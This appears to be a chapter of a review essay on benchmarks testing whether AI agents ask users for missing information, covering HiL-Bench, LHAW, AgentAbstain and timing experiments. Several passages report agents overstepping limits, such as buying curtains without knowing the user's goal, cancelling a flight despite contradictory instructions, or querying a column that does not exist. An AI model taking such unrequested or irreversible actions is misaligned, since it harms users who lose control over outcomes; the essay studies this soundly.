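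HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) is a detailed example. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests AI models, released it in April 2026.

### How HiL-Bench works

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 tasks built from two existing collections. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent has to fix real problems in large codebases. The other half come from BIRD, in which an agent has to answer a plain-language question by writing a database query in SQL.

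Annotators inserted three to five "blockers" into each task. A blocker is a gap that prevents the agent from completing the task correctly and that only the user can fill. About 42% are missing facts. For example, one request is for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't specify how short a quick one is. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in "the Middle East", which users may define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

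The annotators had to choose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing or searching. They ruled out common defaults, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced developer would guess them. They also made sure that the answers weren't in the agent's files and that no answer revealed another. Trinh and colleagues then kept only the tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking and that at least one model usually passed when it had all the missing facts.

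The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. The tool uses another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the task's list of blockers. It returns the stored answer if the question matches a blocker, and "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. One question can resolve only one blocker, and a question that is too broad resolves none.

According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the harness also gives each agent instructions to ask an available, knowledgeable person about anything it can't resolve from its surroundings. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent recognises such gaps and asks about them well, but not whether it would have thought of asking without being told to.

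### The Ask-F1 score

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions in two ways. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that match a blocker. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

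In the paper's example, an agent facing five blockers asks 50 questions and resolves four of the blockers. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. A simple average of precision and recall would have been 44%, so agents could have scored well by asking the user a large number of questions.

The table adds three other agents with the same five blockers.

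| Questions asked | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 100% | 18% |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |

The agent that asks a single good question scores 33%, although it still lacks four of the five facts and will almost certainly fail. The agent that resolves all five blockers with 50 questions can complete the task but scores only 18%. If it does complete the task, and the result is worth more to the user than the trouble of 49 extra questions, it has done better than the agent with the higher score. Ask-F1 includes neither the value of the task nor the burden of a question, so it can't be used to tell which agent asked closer to the right number of questions. Recall and precision are more informative when read separately.

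### Results for the models of early 2026

Trinh and colleagues gave each of four models three attempts at each task. They report pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once.

| Task and model | Pass@3 with all facts | Pass@3 when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 1.7 |
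| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 6.6 |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 4.5 |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 1.8 |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 2.7 |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 4.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in both halves when it had to ask, scoring 39% on databases and 9% on software. The paper's text gives the best results as 38% and 12%, as does *HiL-Bench*, Scale's announcement of the benchmark (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The drop is very large with either set of figures.

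Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgment about when to ask, but the pass rates make this failing look worse than it is, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others, it will resolve all four in 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of attempts. With three attempts, it will succeed at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on databases. To resolve all four in 90% of attempts, it would have to resolve each one more than 97% of the time. Recall is therefore a better measure of how often these models noticed a gap and asked about it. On databases, recall was low for the two GPT models and middling for the other two, and no model got above 36% on software.

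Trinh and colleagues suggest that missing information is harder to detect in software tasks because so much of programming follows general practice that a model can always fall back on a common pattern. Database tasks depend on an organisation's own definitions, which a model is more likely to identify as missing.

### Models that rarely ask and models that ask imprecisely

GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although the average task had four blockers, so it could hardly have passed even with good questions. More than half of its questions matched a blocker, so the main problem was that it didn't notice the gaps or didn't treat them as worth asking about. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly. In one task, it had to find records that showed "stable economic conditions". According to its documentation, the database had no column for economic resilience, but GPT-5.4 wrote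 a query using that column anyway.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, more than there were blockers, but only about a third of them matched one. Claude Opus 4.6 asked roughly as many questions about software as about databases, but its precision was 54% on databases and 26% on software. The GPT models would have benefited from asking more questions, whereas Gemini and Claude needed to ask better ones, at least by the benchmark's standard.

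That strict standard makes models look less precise than a colleague might find them. The tool replies "irrelevant question" to anything that isn't on its list, including sensible questions about details the annotators didn't think of. An agent that puts two questions in one message gets at most one answer. The model behind the tool also makes mistakes. When Trinh and colleagues compared it with human annotators, it recognised 91% of the questions the humans considered relevant. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four blockers has about a 31% chance that at least one will be rejected. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but this lowers its precision.

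The announcement also reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", cases where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The figure is 9 out of 20 database failures in which Claude had no ask_human tool, so it doesn't show that Claude would choose not to ask. With the tool, the figure was 8 out of 20, or 40%, compared with 29% to 35% for the other models. The numbers are too small to show that Claude differs from the others in this respect.

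### Looking before asking

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. Trinh and colleagues designed the blockers so that the agent would discover them only as it worked. They tested this on the database tasks by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the request and the ask_human tool, but no way to inspect the database, run queries or read the organisation's definitions. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

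The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request. But to ask what "overall rating" means, an agent first has to explore the database and discover that it has seven columns with similar labels. Low recall can therefore come from too little exploration as well as from reluctance to ask. A fixed round of questions at the start, like the one Ding and colleagues describe in ChatGPT Deep Research, would also miss most of these gaps.

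### The leaderboard in December 2026

The April 2026 results no longer describe the strongest models. This table compares some early December scores from Scale's leaderboard with the paper's averages of the two halves.

| Model | Paper, average of both halves | Leaderboard, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | not tested | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not tested | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 76.0 |
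| GPT-6.1 Terra | not tested | 68.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not tested | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 4.3 |

Scale Labs does not label the metric behind its ranked scores, but it is almost certainly pass@3. Most of the scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), which would be unlikely if they were Ask-F1. The two older GPT models' scores are also close to their pass@3 in the paper and far below their Ask-F1.

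Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each score about 15 points higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, and Scale gives no reason. Something in the test other than the model may have changed, so some of the rise from 24% to 80% may not be progress. Within the leaderboard alone, the score still more than doubled, from 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 80% for Muse Wonder. Some of that progress must have been on software tasks. Even if Muse Wonder passed all 150 database tasks, it must have passed at least 89 of the 150 software tasks, or 59%, while the best model in April passed about one in ten.

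Meta released Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, and advertises in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that the model asks for clarification when needed. Meta has a financial tie to Scale, the company that runs the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board, according to Nusca (2025). These ties are a reason to want an independent test of Muse Wonder's first place. They matter less for the general trend, because Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, which other companies make, are within the margin of error of about four points.

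Training on similar tasks could explain part of the rise. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks, and Elfeki and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning on such tasks improved a small model's questions. Scale Labs allows a model on its leaderboards only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts, but the HiL-Bench ranking lists seven Claude models, so the rule can't mean that each company gets only one try. Separate scores for the 100 private tasks would help settle whether training contributed to the rise, but the ranking doesn't give them.

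General ability doesn't seem to fully explain the differences in scores either. GPT-5.5 scored four times as high as GPT-5.4, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, somewhat below GPT-5.5. These differences would make more sense if developers had trained only some models to ask, but they don't prove that developers did so.

Pass@3 also doesn't measure how many questions a model asked. A model could reach 80% with four well-chosen questions per task or with forty. The new scores are strong evidence that the leading models no longer under-explore on these tasks as badly as their predecessors did in the spring, but they don't show whether those models now ask too many questions.

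### The effect of the harness

The leaderboard scores come almost entirely from SWE-agent, a research harness. In May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues tested some of the products that people use, including Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 (*HiL-Dynamics*, 2026). With their default instructions, Claude Code passed 3% of tasks and Codex passed 7%. The same two models score about 40% on the leaderboard.

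Both products have their own tool for asking the user, but they seldom used it. Trinh and colleagues found that some harnesses allow questions mainly during planning, and discourage or even prevent them once the agent has started to write code. Most blockers appear only during the work, so an agent in such a harness usually discovers what it needs to ask after planning has ended.

The researchers then added an ask_human tool and more forceful instructions. One version told the agent that it "MUST ask" and would fail the task if it didn't. Codex's pass rate rose from 7% to 53%, and its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. The same wording raised Claude Code's pass rate only to 12%. Claude Code improved more when the instructions no longer allowed it to settle questions by inferring answers from the code. Apparently it hadn't asked because it treated its own inferences as correct. Its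 best pass rate was 15%.

A few sentences of instruction changed Codex's behaviour more than most new models have. It asked nine times as many questions because it was told it would otherwise fail, so the increase is not evidence that it values knowledge.

### When the missing information doesn't matter

The warning that Codex would fail if it didn't ask was true, because Trinh and colleagues had discarded every task that models could pass without asking. The same warning would often be false in ordinary work. HiL-Bench doesn't measure how often real tasks need a question, and an agent that learned from it to expect several gaps in every request might pester users whose requests were clear. Anthropic had an equivalent problem with web search.

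*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026), an earlier benchmark from Scale, included gaps that don't matter. The researchers took tasks from three collections, covering software repair, office work in a simulated company, and the use of online tools. A program picked out the details in each request, such as its goal, constraints and input files, then deleted some of them or made them vaguer. The researchers ran agents on the resulting tasks without clarification. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if agents consistently failed, "divergent" if they sometimes succeeded, and "benign" if they reliably succeeded. This produced 285 incomplete tasks.

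The late-2025 models differed greatly in how often they asked the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked far more than the others and gained a lot from it. On software repair, it did as well as it had with complete instructions. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only a small fraction of attempts but gained more per question. Pu and colleagues consider the strongest agents to be those that gain the most from each question.

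Gain per question is a poor guide to whether an agent asked too much, though. Suppose one agent asks one question per task and passes 20 percentage points more tasks as a result, while another asks four and passes 40 points more. The first gains 20 points per question and the second only 10, but the second agent's three extra questions added 20 points, or nearly 7 each. Those questions were worth asking if the burden of each is judged equal to losing 2 points, but not if it is judged equal to losing 10.

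GPT-5.2's readiness to ask also counts against a conclusion from HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues describe each company's models as having a stable style of failure that comes from training, and say the GPT models' style is not asking. Two months earlier, Pu and colleagues had reported the opposite for a GPT model. The difference in models or harnesses could explain the conflicting results, but a style that changes this much between tests isn't very stable.

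*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tests most directly whether agents ask about the facts that matter. In its 43 tasks, the agent makes a plan, such as a schedule for drivers or an assignment of nurses to shifts, and an operator knows facts that the agent doesn't. A program that computes the optimal plan determines which of these facts would change it. Other facts are worded similarly but don't change the plan, so an agent can tell the two kinds apart only by thinking about how each would affect the plan.

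Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the optimal plan and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. Even an ideal agent would uncover a few facts that don't change the plan, since it may be worth asking whether a driver is on leave even if the answer turns out to be no. But the gap should be much wider for agents that chose their questions by the value of the answers. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

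Benchmarks for other kinds of work point to similar problems. In the multi-turn conversations of ClarifyMT-Bench, models tended to answer before clarifying what the user meant. Ambig-SWE and *Ask or Assume?* use incomplete versions of problems from SWE-bench, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro. In Ambig-SWE, models solved more problems when they could question a simulated user, but had trouble telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones. In *Ask or Assume?*, a system with a separate agent for spotting gaps did better than a single agent that had to spot them while writing code. DiscoBench consists of ambiguous search requests, where more searching can't reveal which meaning the user intended, and agents that searched repeatedly often did worse than agents that guessed.

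### Users who always answer correctly

The simulated user in HiL-Bench replies at once, never loses patience and always has the exact answer, so asking takes the agent little more than a step and some computation. A good score therefore doesn't show that the agent would weigh the value of a question against the time someone would spend answering it.

Pu and colleagues varied how much of a burden questions would be by describing the user differently, from a supervisor with plenty of time to a busy executive. The agents asked the executive fewer questions, got more information from each one, and failed more often. An agent that took the burden into account would ask fewer questions, but so would one that had merely learned from its training data that people don't bother executives. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying the burden while keeping the job title the same.

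Real people also give worse answers than simulated ones. Zhou had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When an agent showed them a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a simulated user that hadn't been adjusted to match human behaviour.

When users leave things out, some questions will be less useful because the agent may have to ask twice, but guessing and waiting for a correction also becomes riskier. In the earlier example from REVOIR, a clarifying question added only 0.04 to the expected score because the user would correct a poor first answer 40% of the time. If 43% of those corrections lack the necessary fact, the user gives a useful one only about 23% of the time. The expected score for answering at once is then 0.5 + 0.23 × 0.9, or about 0.71, so a question that leads to a score of 0.9 adds about 0.19.

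## Experiments on noticing a gap, asking about it and asking in time

An agent that fails a HiL-Bench task may have missed the gap, noticed it and guessed, asked about the wrong thing, or asked too late. These failures need different remedies. Encouraging a model to ask won't help much if it doesn't notice the gap. In 2026 several groups ran experiments to test for these failures separately.

### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

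Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models recognize ambiguous questions and whether they ask for clarification, using the same 1,000 factual questions for both tests. Human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one test, ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, the researchers told the models to answer the question, and another model checked whether each response asked for clarification. The table gives the results for six of the ten models.

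| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

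Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions when prompted to look for ambiguity, but none asked about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

The models were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, though. GPT-4.1 called 76% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it said the same of 52% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which separated them best, flagged ambiguous questions only 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions of any model, but it asked slightly more often when the question was clear.

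The two tests also give the model different instructions. Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous makes it look for other meanings, which asking it for an answer doesn't do. A model that passes the first test could therefore fail the second because it never noticed the ambiguity, rather than because it noticed and didn't act on it.

The asking rates are also rough. The model that checked the responses found that 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions contained an answer, none was a refusal and 0.3% asked something. At least 99% should therefore have been labelled as plain answers, but only 92% were. The labels were inconsistent more often than they recorded a clarifying question. Even if every inconsistent response had contained a question, GPT-4.1 would still have asked less than a tenth of the time.

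Su and Cardie then repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages relevant to each question. With the passages, models answered more accurately and asked for clarification less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's asking rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie think models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, because several models then called fewer questions ambiguous. But in their results, the passages helped nine of the ten models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference between the two kinds of question rose from 24 to 34 points. Because the models became better at recognising ambiguity but asked about it less, this is stronger evidence of a gap between recognising and asking than the original comparison.

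Su and Cardie suggest that training rewarded direct answers, but they didn't test this. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Acting without a task

Stronger evidence comes from agents that write down that they lack information and then act anyway. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 situations from the middle of recorded runs in simulated household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the history, current surroundings and available actions unchanged. They prompted five models to think first, then reply with either one action or one question for the user, and collected ten responses per situation from each model.

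| Model | Household chores | Science experiments | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | asked 19%, acted 81% | asked 63%, acted 37% | asked 5%, acted 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | asked 23%, acted 73% | asked 57%, acted 42% | asked 3%, acted 96% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | asked 11%, acted 88% | asked 6%, acted 92% | asked 0.4%, acted 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | asked 8%, acted 92% | asked 6%, acted 92% | asked 0%, acted 99% |
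| Qwen3-8B | asked 1%, acted 99% | asked 4%, acted 92% | asked 0%, acted 92% |

ScienceWorld has a built-in command for displaying the task, and Liu, Lin and colleagues counted its use as asking. The higher rates in the science experiments therefore don't mean that models were more willing to question a person there. Judging by their totals, the command accounts for about 93% of the asking in ScienceWorld. Models asked the user a question in only about 140 of the 7,500 responses.

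Models acted much more often when the situation had an obvious next step. For example, an agent that has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe would obviously open the safe next. In household situations like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

That difference is partly sensible. Opening a safe does little harm and can be undone, and an agent that has carried a phone to a safe was probably going to put it inside. Asking at that moment has little value because the user's answer would rarely change the step. But in the shop the obvious next step is often to buy, and buying something without knowing what the user wants is hard to defend. Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, wrote that the goal wasn't stated, inferred that the user wanted grey curtains because it had just selected grey, and bought them.

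The written reasoning shows which step failed in some models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in the shop, and in 920 of those responses it acknowledged that the task was missing, so it noticed the gap but didn't ask. GPT-5.4, which labelled the responses, classified all 920 of those actions as dependent on what the user wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the gap in fewer than 3% of its actions in any environment, but it usually returned only about a hundred characters of reasoning, so these responses don't show whether it noticed.

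The setup is artificial, since real users don't send "xxxx". A history full of sensible steps also gives an agent some reason to believe that a task exists and is going well. The prompt allowed the model to ask a question but didn't tell it to ask when the task was unclear.

Liu, Lin and colleagues propose that such behaviour comes from training on recorded runs. If the surroundings usually suggest what the recorded agent did next, a model can learn to copy the action without consulting the task. They fine-tuned seven smaller models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on runs with complete task descriptions and measured each model's attention (its internal weighting of earlier text) to the description. As training went on, attention to the description fell and attention to the current surroundings rose. Attention weights are an uncertain guide to what a model relies on, but a second test also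 supported the explanation. When the researchers swapped in a different task that made the recorded action wrong, the models in most cases repeated that action more often later in training. The explanation remains a guess for GPT-5.6 Sol because the tests used only smaller models.

An agent can be confident in its next action but unsure what the user wants, and a single confidence score can hide that uncertainty. Matsnev (2026) prompted agents to report their confidence in the action and their uncertainty about the request separately, in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. In a version of ALFWorld with ambiguous tasks, this raised the average F1 score for clarification, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, by 73% over a standard agent that estimated its uncertainty. Only the prompt changed, so the five models could already assess the request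 to some extent but didn't use that assessment when deciding whether to ask.

### Stating an assumption, and asking about the wrong thing

An agent that notices a gap can ask about it, guess silently, or state its assumption and carry on. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. Most GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, tended to state their assumptions. Models from Google and the Qwen family more often filled the gap without mentioning it. If a model silently assumes that a traveller has a car, someone who relies on public transport might book a hotel before discovering that the plan requires one.

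A stated assumption is easy to correct if the user reads it before relying on the result. The REVOIR experiments showed that questions lose much of their value when the user can easily fix a wrong answer. A low asking rate therefore makes models that state their assumptions look worse than they are, but an agent that has already made a purchase without asking is still at fault.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and two specialised research agents on requests for long reports, after removing details such as the time period or replacing technical terms with vague ones. The agents often didn't notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they often wrote the report without asking. Their reports met the user's original needs less well. For the two agents whose citations were checked, the sources supported the claims about as often as with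 the full requests, so a reader wouldn't discover the problem by checking the sources. None of the agents had a tool for messaging the user, so they could only have asked by replying with a question instead of a report.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) has more recent results for agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. In tasks that required finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Leading models evidently don't ask readily in every setting, despite the high HiL-Bench scores of late 2026, which agents earned with instructions to ask.

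The questions were often useless. Of the 609 that the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither. On information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the original request stated the same requirements.

### Working out what is missing

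To ask well, an agent has to know which facts it lacks and how many. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles for which a program can work this out exactly. Suppose an agent knows that an animal can swim and is a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. The agent can always identify the animal from three facts: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. An agent that asks about gills first can stop if the answer is yes, but needs all three answers if the animal is a turtle. In the harder puzzles, the agent needs up to four facts and asks for one at a time.

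The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the logic puzzles, only 0.6% of their answers were that nothing was missing, but they were poor at judging how much was missing. With two missing facts, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked for the smallest set of facts that would settle the puzzle, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two missing facts, or 20% with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little.

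The same models could solve the logic puzzles when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, so their difficulty was in choosing questions and knowing when to stop. They also gained nothing by stopping early, because the main measure was whether they had gathered enough to determine the answer, with no deduction for extra questions. Stopping early here is under-exploration by any standard that gives a correct answer some value. It would also hurt an agent on HiL-Bench, where leaving a single gap unfilled means failing.

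A poor first question did much less harm. When a model's first question failed to find a fact it needed but its second succeeded, the model went on to gather enough information almost as often as when its first question was good. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. Asking the same number of questions over more turns usually worked better than asking them together, since the model can use each answer to choose its next question.

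Order also mattered in medical cases, where models that asked questions in the wrong order diagnosed less accurately even when they eventually collected every necessary fact. In an example on Huang and colleagues' project page, a patient has pain in one arm. The model first learns that the pain is worst in the hand, then asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If the pain were worst in the forearm, the right next question would be about redness of the skin.

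The 0.6% figure needs the same caution as Su and Cardie's recognition rates. Every puzzle lacked one to four facts, so a model that always claimed something was missing would have scored perfectly on that measure.

### Why each case needs a counterpart

An agent that refuses every request would look careful in a test containing only requests it should refuse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to prevent this. The two tasks in a pair share a simulated environment and differ in one detail. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a law. In one version, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025, so the agent should hold back. In the other, the records agree and the agent should write the briefing.

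The main score counts a pair only if the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

The 17 models, the newest from spring 2026, passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for holding back. Excess caution explains at most the 19.4% of action tasks they failed, so they distinguished the two kinds to a considerable extent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired scores, 59.5% and 59.4%, but Gemini did better on cases that called for action (90.5% to Claude's 76.5%) and Claude did better on those that didn't (79.0% to Gemini's 65.4%). A test with only one kind of case would have put one of them about 14 points ahead.

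The benchmark counts both refusing and asking for clarification as holding back, so it doesn't measure asking alone. But it does test whether agents take the stakes into account. About half of the pairs involve changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest only require a report. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the pairs that involve a change and 61.8% of those that only require a report. An agent that weighed consequences should have held back more often where a mistake might be permanent, unless the warning signs in those pairs were harder to spot.

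In some tasks, the warning sign appears only after the agent has started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead even though the sign had already appeared in a tool's output. Evidently, models don't always act on information they have been shown. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out, correctly, that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

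### Supplying the missing fact at a chosen moment

The harm from asking late is hard to measure by watching agents ask, because models that ask early may also be better in other ways. Gulati and colleagues avoided this problem in May 2026 by taking the decision away from the agent. They disabled the tool for asking and had the harness insert the missing fact as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

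They first measured how many actions each model took with complete instructions. The message then arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through a run of that length. If a task usually took 20 actions, the 30% message came at the sixth. For comparison, they ran each task both with complete instructions and with the fact missing throughout. The experiment used 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW and four models from late 2025, with three attempts in each condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

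The tasks came from MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of online tools), TheAgentCompany (which simulates office work) and SWE-Bench Pro. When a goal is missing, the agent isn't told clearly what to produce. When an input is missing, it isn't told where the data is, and when a constraint is missing, it isn't told a rule such as a date range. The table gives pass@3.

| Collection and missing fact | Complete from the start | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
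|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

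On MCP-Atlas, models did almost as well when they learned the goal 10% of the way through a task as when they knew it from the start. At 30%, most of the benefit was gone, and at 70% the information no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how much of the work depends on the missing fact. In one task, the user wanted CSV data for a spreadsheet, but the models assumed JSON. When they learned the right format halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

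The benefit of learning about an input was smaller at first and declined more slowly. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look. This takes extra steps, but they are useful, and the agent may find the answer before the user supplies it. The result fits the earlier distinction between gaps an agent can close by research and gaps only the user can fill.

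The steep curve for goals comes from only 18 combinations of a model and a task. Of these, 14 succeeded when the message came at 10% and 9 when it came at 30%. TheAgentCompany showed no clear effect of timing across 65 combinations, probably because agents seldom completed its tasks even with full instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the goal was still useful late in the run. Goals are best settled early when the first few actions determine the rest, as in MCP-Atlas's short tasks, but they don't always have to be settled by the 10% mark.

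Gulati and colleagues' results contradict the statement in their abstract that clarification of any type after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received a missing constraint 90% of the way through a run had a pass@3 of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never received it. Receiving missing goals or inputs late also helped on that benchmark. The strongest support for the statement comes from MCP-Atlas, where agents that received missing inputs at 90% scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 with no clarification. With 28 combinations, that is a difference of about two successes, which could easily be chance.

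The SWE-Bench Pro figures also need caution, because they make late clarification look better than it was. Some of the tasks took only one action with complete instructions, so for those tasks the messages for all five timings arrived at the first action. The size of this effect can't be worked out from the published averages.

### Three hundred sessions in which agents could ask

Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models decide whether to ask for information. Each model had 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, with a tool for asking a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told the agent to use the tool to get it. This makes Gemini's rate more striking, and the other two rates might have been lower without the warning.

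The paper classifies GPT-5.2 as an over-clarifier because it asked questions in 52% of sessions, but that rate alone doesn't show that it asks too readily. Every task had something missing, and GPT-5.2 failed to ask in the other 48% of sessions. Some of the gaps were harmless, and asking about those may have been wasteful. Showing that the model asks too readily would have required matching sessions with complete instructions, like the pairs in AgentAbstain, or a penalty for each question. On these tasks, pass@3 was only 8 to 10 percentage points higher with complete instructions than with a goal or input missing, so even a modest penalty could have made many questions not worth asking.

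The number of questions per session is better evidence of over-querying. GPT-5.2 asked 89 questions across the 52 sessions in which it asked any, while Claude never asked more than one per session. The simulated user was set up to give the missing information whenever an agent asked, so GPT-5.2's 37 follow-up questions probably gained it little. But GPT-5.2 couldn't have predicted that, and a real user might have answered only part of the first question.

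GPT-5.2 completed 3 sessions successfully, and Claude completed 11. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, but only as a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in how well they do the work.

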